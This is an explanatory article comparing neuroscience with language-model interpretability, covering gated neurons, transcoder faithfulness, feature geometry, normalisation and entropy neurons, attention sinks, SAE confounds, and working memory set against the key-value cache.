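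XOR worked whether the synapses were close together or scattered, and in three neurons of different shapes. In repeated runs with new random inputs, it appeared at least 18 times out of 20. It failed when all the synapses in a pathway fired at the same instant, because a single burst could not keep the voltage high. When 140 synapses were each active 10 times a second, the neuron fired, but at 40 times a second the same synapses stopped it from firing. Li and colleagues describe 40 times a second as a strong drive rather than ordinary background activity, and they say the mechanism still needs testing in living neurons.

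### Imitating a neuron with a deep network

Another way to measure the computation inside a neuron is to see how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London did this for a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. They trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire, millisecond by millisecond, from the recent activity at every synapse.

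One hidden unit was enough to imitate a point neuron, but a good fit to the pyramidal cell took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. That network scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in voltage. The NMDA receptors accounted for most of the difficulty. In the first version of the study, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) reported that a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the same cell once these receptors were removed from it.

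The cell here was again a simulation, though a detailed one that biophysicists built from measurements. The number of layers needed, seven, depends on the kind of network, how the researchers trained it and how good a fit they wanted, and doesn't count anything in the cell. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review later work in which accuracy rose gradually with depth, and simulated human neurons were harder to imitate than rat neurons at each depth tested. The comparison with a point neuron is more informative than the number seven because it shows that the cell's inputs interact in ways a single weighted sum cannot capture. Even so, some useful models of brain circuits leave out dendrites.

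The deep network does not explain the neuron either. It predicts the neuron's output very well, but its training did not require its layers to correspond to branches, receptors or stages in the cell. Transcoders have the same weakness, because they are trained to reproduce a layer's output and their features need not correspond to the steps that produce it.

### Neurons that multiply

The MLP neurons in models such as Llama and Qwen are not quite point neurons. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them, after passing one through a curve called SiLU:

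output = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the rescaled residual stream that the layer reads, and g and u are lists of learned weights. SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive, so the first sum gates the second. Individual gated neurons can still be interpretable, but the multiplication makes it harder to say how much each input contributed.

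Suppose one feature represents "the text is in French" and another represents "a number comes next". The gate g responds only to the first, and u responds only to the second. When both features are present, g·x is 3 and u·x is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the output is about 2.86 × 2, or 5.7. Removing the French feature makes the gate SiLU(0), which is 0, and removing the number feature makes u·x 0, so either removal reduces the output to 0. As with the AND unit in the first section, each feature appears to be responsible for the whole 5.7, and the two attributions add up to 11.4, twice the actual effect.

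Starting from nothing and adding one feature at a time gives the opposite answer, since neither feature produces any output alone. Gradient methods, which multiply a feature's strength by how sensitive the output is to it, give about 6.5 and 5.7. One can make the numbers add up by averaging over the two orders in which the features could arrive, a method known as the Shapley value. Each then gets about 2.9. But two features that each added 2.9 independently would get the same scores. To tell the cases apart, one has to measure the interaction directly:

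interaction = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

In the French example this is 5.7 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5.7, so the whole effect comes from the combination. For two independent features it would be zero.

Measuring one interaction takes four runs of the model, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If SiLU passed its input through unchanged, one could multiply out the two sums, much as Kamath and colleagues did for attention scores, but each of a layer's thousands of neurons would have its own long list of feature pairs. With the actual SiLU, this expansion is not exact, because the gate's response to one feature depends on all the others. Interactions can also involve three or more features.

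A gated neuron only loosely resembles a dendrite. It has no branches, and all its inputs arrive at once, so nothing within it corresponds to the timing that mattered so much in Li and colleagues' simulation. The multiplication is in its formula, and is lost only when an explanation replaces it with a sum.

### What a transcoder does with an interaction

Transcoders were partly an attempt to get around this problem. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits (2024)* showed that replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives the connections between features fixed strengths, which attribution graphs rely on. The nonlinear part of the computation now happens inside the transcoder's features, each of which adds up its inputs and activates if the total is high enough.

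An attribution graph can fail to show how features interact. Suppose a transcoder feature receives an input of 1 from each of two earlier features. Depending on its threshold, it may be an AND unit, which needs both inputs to activate, or an OR unit, which needs only one. On a prompt where both earlier features are active, the graph shows two incoming edges of strength 1 in either case. A researcher would have to check the threshold or remove the inputs one at a time to tell which kind of unit it is.

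A more serious possibility is that the transcoder does not compute its output the way the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example. The original layer takes the absolute value of each entry in a list of numbers, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, most of whose entries were zero, and it learned this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, account for 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that detected this input and output the whole answer.

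The penalty on active features explains why. On the repeated input, the correct mechanism needs three active features, one for each entry, while the memorised answer needs one. Leaving out the entries that are zero, a feature of this kind might be:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) × (1, 1, 1)

On the input (1, 1, 1), this feature alone produces exactly the right output. If the first entry falls to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Measuring reconstruction error on (1, 1, 1) would not reveal this difference, because the error there is zero.

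Olah proposes using this difference to fix the problem, by training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This training removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that an explanation should probably ignore. Olah asks readers to treat the informal note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. It shows that a transcoder can be accurate on its training data and wrong about the mechanism, but it does not measure how often this happens in language models.

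An ordinary transcoder has to match the model's activations after each layer, which limits how far it can depart from the model's computation. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four combinations that make the answer true and four more for cases where one XOR is false.

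As in Olah's example, the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers as well adds very little to the penalty, whereas activating an extra feature in a later layer adds more. A longer LessWrong post, also titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, looks for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not show this imbalance. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

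This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in those models. Readers of the post also pointed out that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs. A lookup table completely describes its behaviour on those 16, and the shortcut would matter more if it failed on other inputs, which the toy experiment did not test. The result still adds to the doubts about the Copenhagen and Denmark example, where the cross-layer graph had shorter paths than the separate transcoders. A shorter path may better summarise what several layers do together, or it may skip a step that the model needs.

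### Days on a circle

The methods so far assume that a feature is one direction that varies only in strength, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B appeared to use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

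On a circle, each day is 360 ÷ 7, or about 51 degrees, from the next, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. The coordinates of the new position depend on products of the old ones:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A model that did its calendar arithmetic this way would need interactions between features, because no weighted sum of the separate coordinates gives the right answer. Later work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) suggests that Llama instead reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. A circular arrangement therefore doesn't prove that the model calculates with the circle.

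The 2024 study also proposed that positions between two days represent the times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and measured how far the time moved the activation around the circle. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

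They then changed the activations directly in sentences where the model had to predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a different direction, which separated "early" from "late", moved it by between one and two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not on the circle.

The gaps did not seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed close to the direction of one of them and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Part of the stepwise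 pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and weekdays are already discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or quantities. For weekdays, though, the simpler description with one feature per day may lose very little.

### Counting along a curve

Character counts are a better example of a curved representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, which don't directly show how long a line is, so it has to keep count of the characters. It represents the count as a position along a curve (a manifold) that occupies only a few dimensions.

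A curve allows something that a single direction does not. If the count n were just the strength of one feature, an MLP neuron could respond to high counts or to low ones but not to 42 in particular. Suppose instead that the model stores the pair (n, n²), which traces a parabola. A ReLU neuron can then compute:

ReLU(84n − n² − 1763.5)

This equals 0.5 when n is 42 and 0 for every other whole number. The human dendrite responds best to one level of input because of its unusual spikes, but an ordinary neuron in a model can do the same if the model has laid out the information along a curve. The parabola is only an illustration, and the curve in Claude has a different shape.

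A feature dictionary describes the curve as a family of features, each active over part of the range. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so the model can compare the current count with the line width and estimate how many characters remain. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, which lets a weighted sum determine whether the word will fit. Interventions on the model supported this account, and the researchers found character sequences that disrupted the counting.

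In this case, someone who looked at the features one by one could easily miss what they do together, even though the separate features are not wrong. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features of this kind in open models and reports that automatically generated labels often left out their role in counting. Olah treats this as a problem of simplicity rather than faithfulness. Many small features can approximate a curve accurately, but they make the explanation longer and less helpful.

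There is also evidence that such a curve develops because it is useful. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. Removing the directions that represent the character count made no difference early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is dangerous to let interpretability methods search for any shape at all, even if models can store information on curves. The paper examines causal abstraction, a common standard for claiming that a network implements an algorithm. The standard requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables under which changing a variable has the same effect in both.

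To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers run the network on one input, replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds a variable with its value from a second input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most have allowed only linear mappings, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it, although the definition does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under some fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer's activations still identify the input and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

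An extreme mapping shows why. Because an activation identifies its input, the mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and return an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The swap test then succeeds every time, even if only the mapping implements the algorithm.

This also happens with mappings that researchers can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task from the "Anna and Paul" example, where a model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, untrained Pythia models, which are small open models whose weights start out random, passed the swap test perfectly. In the 410-million-parameter version, an eight-layer mapping scored close to 100 per cent throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000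 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores broadly followed its ability at the task.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. In another experiment, on a small network that judged whether pairs of vectors were equal, one of the three algorithms scored only about 50 per cent even with the nonlinear mapping, which the researchers suspect was too small. Success on held-out inputs is therefore some evidence for a nonlinear explanation, but the randomly initialised models also succeeded on held-out inputs.

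Like restricting the mapping, pruning a model until only a small circuit remains may create the computation that researchers then attribute to the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* raises this concern. Earlier work had shown that similar methods can find circuits that perform vision tasks in networks with random weights.

Linear methods can miss information that lies on a curve, while unrestricted ones can find an algorithm that the network does not use. There is no general rule for how much flexibility to allow, but researchers can test a claim about a particular curve more strictly than with the swap test alone. Gupta and colleagues checked whether ordinary text ever produced activations between those for the weekdays, and whether moving an activation there changed the model's predictions about time. Researchers can also fit the same mapping to an untrained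 copy of the model. If it scores just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

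## Shared settings: neuromodulators, normalisation and attention sinks

In dendrites and gated neurons, particular inputs interact in one place, but other influences act on a whole system at once. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how many neurons and synapses behave, as norepinephrine does through astrocytes. In a transformer, normalisation multiplies everything a layer reads at one position by a single number. Both neuromodulators and normalisation can change what a fixed set of connections does.

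### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

The best-known biological example is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, which filters food and repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm, which chews food and repeats about every ten seconds. Eve Marder and other neuroscientists have identified the neurons in both circuits and mapped their connections.

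In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) identified neuromodulation as one of the main things one needs to know about, beyond the wiring diagram, to understand such a circuit. Modulators affect every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. A synapse that is visible under the microscope may do nothing in one chemical state and have a strong effect in another. The wiring diagram therefore shows a range of possible circuits, and the modulators determine which of them is operating.

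*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances modulate this ganglion, compares four of them, and finds that they shift the circuit towards different patterns of activity. The circuit also depends on some modulation. When Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) cut off the ganglion's modulatory inputs, the pyloric rhythm slowed and the relative timing of its neurons changed within 30 minutes (*Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*).

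Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, showed that one modulator can substantially rearrange the circuit. After they cut the same inputs, the pyloric rhythm stopped or became too weak to analyse in 7 of 19 preparations. When they then bathed the ganglion in a neuropeptide, a small signalling molecule made of amino acids, the lost pyloric rhythms came back and a gastric mill rhythm started. LPG neurons, which normally fire only with the pyloric rhythm, now took part in both.

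LPG also linked the two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm sped up during one phase of chewing and slowed during another, and both effects disappeared when the researchers killed the LPG neurons with light. The researchers also had to silence a neuron that the peptide's natural source inhibits, so the neuropeptide did not do all of this alone. Still, someone with only the wiring diagram would have assigned LPG to the pyloric circuit, which is correct only some of the time.

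### How normalisation connects everything

Many current models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm. If h is the residual stream at one position and d is the number of entries in it, then:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / |h|, where |h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

The result has length √d, whatever the length of h. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. Both versions also multiply each entry by a learned number that, unlike |h|, is the same for every input.

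As the first section explained, a component that writes a very large output weakens everything else the next block reads, while one that cancels part of the vector shortens it and strengthens the rest. Every component can therefore indirectly affect almost every later one, even if no later component reads the direction it writes in. An attribution graph with frozen normalisation leaves out all these indirect effects.

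Normalisation is much cruder than neuromodulation. Cells respond to a neuromodulator according to their receptors, so the same modulator can strengthen one synapse while silencing another, and its effects can last for minutes or hours. Normalisation scales the whole vector by one factor and recalculates that factor at each position and before each block.

### Neurons that lower confidence

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more, and the output layer converts it into logits. Scaling every logit down by the same factor leaves their order unchanged but makes the probabilities more even. A model can use this to become less confident without changing its answer.

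Suppose the final residual stream has length 3 and lies entirely in directions the output layer reads. Only two tokens are plausible, and the first leads by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−5)), or 0.993. Now a neuron adds a vector of length 4, perpendicular to the residual stream, in a direction the output layer does not read. The length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5. Normalisation divides by 5 instead of 3, so the readable part shrinks to 3/5 of its previous size. The lead falls from 5 logits to 3, and the probability falls to 0.953.

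The first token is still the most likely, but the second is now about seven times as likely as before. Direct logit attribution, the usual way to measure a component's effect on the output, would miss this change. It multiplies what the component wrote by the output layer's weights, with the scaling factor held at its recorded value. For this neuron, the result would be close to zero.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed that some neurons in GPT-2's last layer had unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these should have shrunk unless they were useful. The neurons became known as entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its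 probabilities.

Stolfo and colleagues first looked at where the entropy neurons write. GPT-2 small's output layer maps a 768-dimensional residual stream to scores for more than 50,000 tokens, yet it is almost unaffected by about a dozen directions in that stream. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with normalisation recalculated and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, freezing normalisation removed most of the effect. They found similar neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

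One of the six neurons seems to act as a hedge. It makes GPT-2's predictions slightly worse when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when text repeats, which is when induction makes the model most confident. The researchers fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. When they held the neuron at its usual level during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity close to its first-pass level, so these heads evidently help drive it.

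The link between induction heads and entropy neurons is less certain in ordinary use. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that the 2024 experiments used exact repeats and short natural repeats, which leaves open what happens when a model must reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) explores whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its context.

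Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find signals of this kind. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some SAE features lie in directions the output layer barely uses. A few of these have a large effect on entropy, apparently through normalisation, while others have almost none. So the feature may well appear in a researcher's dictionary, but freezing the scaling factor removes its link to the output.

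### Where attention goes when a head has nothing to do

An attention head must always attend to something, because softmax makes its weights sum to 1. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it often puts most of its weight on one token, usually the first, whose value vector adds little to the head's output. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A head attending mostly to a sink is a little like a silent synapse in the crab, because its wiring is intact but has little effect. But the head's own queries and keys produce this state, and it can end at the next token.

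The little-read directions also matter here. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the 5 per cent of directions that the output layer of Llama 2 models reads least. Removing them did most of its damage at the first token, although Cancedda had expected the models to use them to keep track of information over long stretches of text. Swapping these parts of the residual stream between unrelated texts, which left the first token unchanged, did not cause the same kind of harm.

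Much of the rest of the space was less critical. When Cancedda kept the least-read directions and removed the quarter of the remaining ones that the output layer reads least, the 13-billion-parameter model's loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The logit lens, a common method, interprets an intermediate activation by passing it through the output layer. It barely detects the directions that support attention sinks, for the same reason that direct attribution misses entropy neurons.

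Sinks usually occur at tokens with massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that are often hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLP layers write the huge values, which stay in the residual stream until layers near the end write opposite values to cancel them.

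In the models studied, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer treats it the same way in every prompt. These layers steer it towards a direction that the early MLP amplifies enormously. The amplification comes from gated neurons whose two weighted sums are nearly proportional, so their product grows with the square of the input.

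Normalisation then removes nearly everything that distinguishes one such token from another. For example, RMSNorm turns the residual streams (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, −3, 4) into about (1.73, 0.003, −0.002) and (1.73, −0.005, 0.007). The next layer receives almost the same vector in both cases, so it can produce nearly the same key every time, and a head can learn queries that match this key by default. Sun and colleagues say massive activations work like extra model parameters, because they supply a nearly constant vector whatever the text.

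This might suggest that sinks need massive activations, but they do not. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity (lower is better) | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Fixed curve applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

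Perplexity measures prediction error, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are. With the fixed curve, the model still used the first token as a sink, but without massive activations. Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, suited to the usual form of normalisation.

The researchers also tried giving each head a gate that depended on the current activation and could turn down the head's output. Sinks disappeared, with little effect on perplexity. This is good evidence that sinks mostly act as an off switch. A strong edge in an attention pattern may therefore carry almost no information, and the first token can receive a great deal of attention whatever word it is.

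### Misleading scores and unstable features

Massive activations also interfere with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to look for features. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can distort both the standard measure of an SAE's accuracy and the ranking of its features.

In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, mainly because of massive activations. SAEs reproduce this direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then:

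unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen 2.5 7B, 1 − w was about 0.0011. The SAE failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction, but this was only 0.33 × 0.0011, or about 0.04 per cent, of the total. A researcher would have correctly reported that the SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, but that figure barely reflects how well it explained the part of the activation that differs from one ordinary word to the next.

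The feature rankings were no more reliable. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions worsen when they remove each one. If a feature matters to the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should also learn it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose that direction is (1, 0). One feature pointing along it, with strength 1, reproduces it exactly. So do two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with strengths of 0.625 each:

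0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.5, 0.375) + (0.5, −0.375) = (1, 0)

The two second entries cancel, but removing the first feature leaves (0.5, −0.375), which contains a signal that was not in the original activation. The model's predictions get worse, which makes the feature look important. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In the four models they tested, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

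The total strength in the example is 1.25 with two features and 1 with a single feature, so penalising total strength should push an SAE towards using the single feature. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. However, the penalty also makes SAEs underestimate feature strengths, as the second section described.

Delisle and Tan prefer to fix this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then had a match in another run, compared with 4 to 39.5 per cent before. Reconstruction of everything else also improved, by as much as 34 per cent in Qwen and by less than 5 per cent in the other models. The correction did not make SAEs stable in general, since roughly half of all features still had no match.

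This problem was absent from two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction held less of the variance, and from the last layer of Pythia-1.4B. Some published SAEs also largely avoid it because their developers normalised the activations first. When comparing SAEs by variance explained, it is still worth checking how much of that variance lies in one direction.

### GPT-2 without normalisation

GPT-2 models still perform well after being fine-tuned to work without normalisation, which suggests that they don't rely on it heavily. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports removing it from GPT-2 small with a loss difference of about 0.05. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

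Removing all the normalisation at once ruins the model. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced the scaling factors with fixed numbers one block at a time, and trained the model a little after each step so it could adjust. On text filtered to leave out tokens that the models had not met in this extra training, the losses were:

| Model | Original | Without normalisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
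| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Some of the increase comes from the extra training. Compared with models that had the same amount of training but kept their normalisation, the increase was only about 0.01 to 0.06. Training for longer did not close the gap.

Removing normalisation stopped the entropy neurons from working. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the removal. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages raised the original model's loss but made no difference in the model without normalisation. That model was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions down from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that the disabled entropy neurons explain only part of this overconfidence.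 On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130, apparently because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of passages.

Attention sinks mostly remained. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent, even though the norm of that token's residual stream was no longer much larger than the others. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks can form without massive activations.

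Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results support this well for next-word prediction, at least in GPT-2, which is small and old by current standards. But the original models did regulate their confidence through normalisation, and the extra training gave them a chance to develop other ways of doing so. An explanation that freezes normalisation will probably account better for which word a model predicts than for its confidence in that word.

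The altered models also let Baroni and colleagues measure how much normalisation interferes with two common methods. In the original GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution's estimates of the effects of attention heads were off by an average of 49 per cent of the effects' size. Without normalisation the error was zero, because the path to the logits is then linear. The other method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation between two prompts. Many researchers had blamed normalisation for this method's errors, but it was no more accurate in the models without normalisation, so most of those errors must come from other nonlinear steps.

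## Memory that current activity does not show: silent working memory and the key-value cache

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a few seconds and then use it, as when people read a phone number and dial it. For decades, most neuroscientists thought that neurons held this information by firing throughout the delay. Some now think that temporarily strengthened synapses hold part of it, and recordings of firing might not reveal that part. A language model does store information outside its current activity, in the key-value cache, where later positions can retrieve it.

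### Persistent firing and the synaptic alternative

In the 1970s, experimenters found that neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys kept firing while the monkeys waited to act on something they had seen. Later work showed that many of these neurons fired only for a particular remembered location, and persistent firing became the standard account of working memory.

Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that sustained, memory-specific firing is the exception among prefrontal neurons, and that it can disappear when a monkey has to do a second task at the same time. In their data, different neurons carried the memory at different moments, and some neurons changed which location they preferred. These results alone do not require a hidden store, because a changing pattern of firing can still hold the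 memory.

Mongillo and colleagues proposed such a store in 2008. Pals, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans*, explain how it works. When a neuron fires, it uses up some of the transmitter at its synapses, which weakens them. Calcium also builds up there, which strengthens them. The result is a product:

strength = fixed weight × calcium level × available transmitter

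The transmitter recovers with a time constant of about 0.2 seconds, and the calcium returns to normal with a time constant of about 1.5 seconds. One second after a burst of firing, less than 1 per cent of the transmitter shortage remains (exp(−1/0.2) ≈ 0.007), compared with about half of the extra calcium (exp(−1/1.5) ≈ 0.51). The neurons that responded to the stimulus therefore have stronger connections than usual, even if they have gone quiet. A weak input to the whole network then makes mainly those neurons fire, and the memory reappears.

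Pals and colleagues built this mechanism into a larger simulation that judged whether a striped pattern was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from an earlier one. Its memory neurons were silent for much of the delay between the two patterns, and its judgements followed a curve similar to people's. Silent storage could therefore support this kind of behaviour, but a simulation cannot show that brains use it.

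### Pinging the brain

In 2017 Wolff and colleagues looked for hidden memories in people. Participants saw two striped patterns, and a cue then indicated which one to remember. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and tried to decode the patterns' orientations from it, but accuracy soon fell to chance. When the researchers flashed a bright, irrelevant image, a technique now called pinging, they could decode the remembered orientation again, as the synaptic account predicted. In a second experiment, participants had to remember both patterns but attend to one of them first. The unattended pattern seemed to leave no trace in the EEG until the ping.

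Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the data and found that the memory of the unattended pattern had not been silent. They could decode the pattern during the delay from the strength of the alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation in the EEG. In the sessions with the clearest signals early in the delay, they could also decode it from the raw voltage just before the ping. The original analysis probably lacked the statistical power to find it.

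If the memory was active all along, the ping must have made it easier to read. Barbosa and colleagues found that EEG signals varied less from trial to trial after a ping. Their simulation of silent memory predicted the opposite, because a fading trace would revive the memory on some trials and not on others. Magnetic pulses to the brain did increase the variability, and unlike pings, they also affect performance on memory tasks. These pulses may therefore revive silent traces, although small differences in the coil's position could also have increased the variability.

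### Firing that comes and goes

In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) recorded from hundreds of prefrontal units at once in monkeys. On each trial, a cue appeared briefly at one of eight locations. The monkey waited about 1.5 seconds and then looked towards where the cue had been.

In averages over many trials, neurons fired throughout the delay, as in the older studies. On single trials, the population switched between "On" states, when a decoder could read the remembered location, and "Off" states, when it could not. On states averaged 0.19 seconds and Off states 0.15 seconds. The location explained 8.2 per cent of the variance in firing rates during On states but only 0.7 per cent during Off states, when firing fell to its background level. Averaging hid these gaps, much as it hid the effects of movement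 in mice.

The researchers then examined the timing of the remaining spikes. If one neuron tends to fire within a few milliseconds of another, the two are probably connected in some way. The pairs that fired this way differed with the remembered location, even during Off states. If both neurons in a pair had responded to a particular cue, the pair showed this timing during the delay after that cue 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. Strengthened synapses would produce both results.

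This is the best evidence so far for a synaptic contribution, but it is indirect. The researchers recorded from a small patch of cortex in each session, and neurons elsewhere may have kept firing during the Off states. They inferred the connections from spikes, and nobody tested whether weakening the synapses would make the monkey forget. The location-specific connections were also not statistically significant during On states, when strengthened synapses should still have been present. Short-term changes in synapses certainly occur, as Barbosa and colleagues accept, but neuroscientists still disagree about how much working memory depends on them.

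### What the cache keeps

A small example shows how a model can retrieve something that its current activity does not contain. Suppose a prompt says that the red box holds a coin and the blue box holds a ring, continues with a few sentences about the weather, and ends with "The red box holds a". One attention head has these entries in its cache:

| Position | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) |
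| "coin" | (5, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
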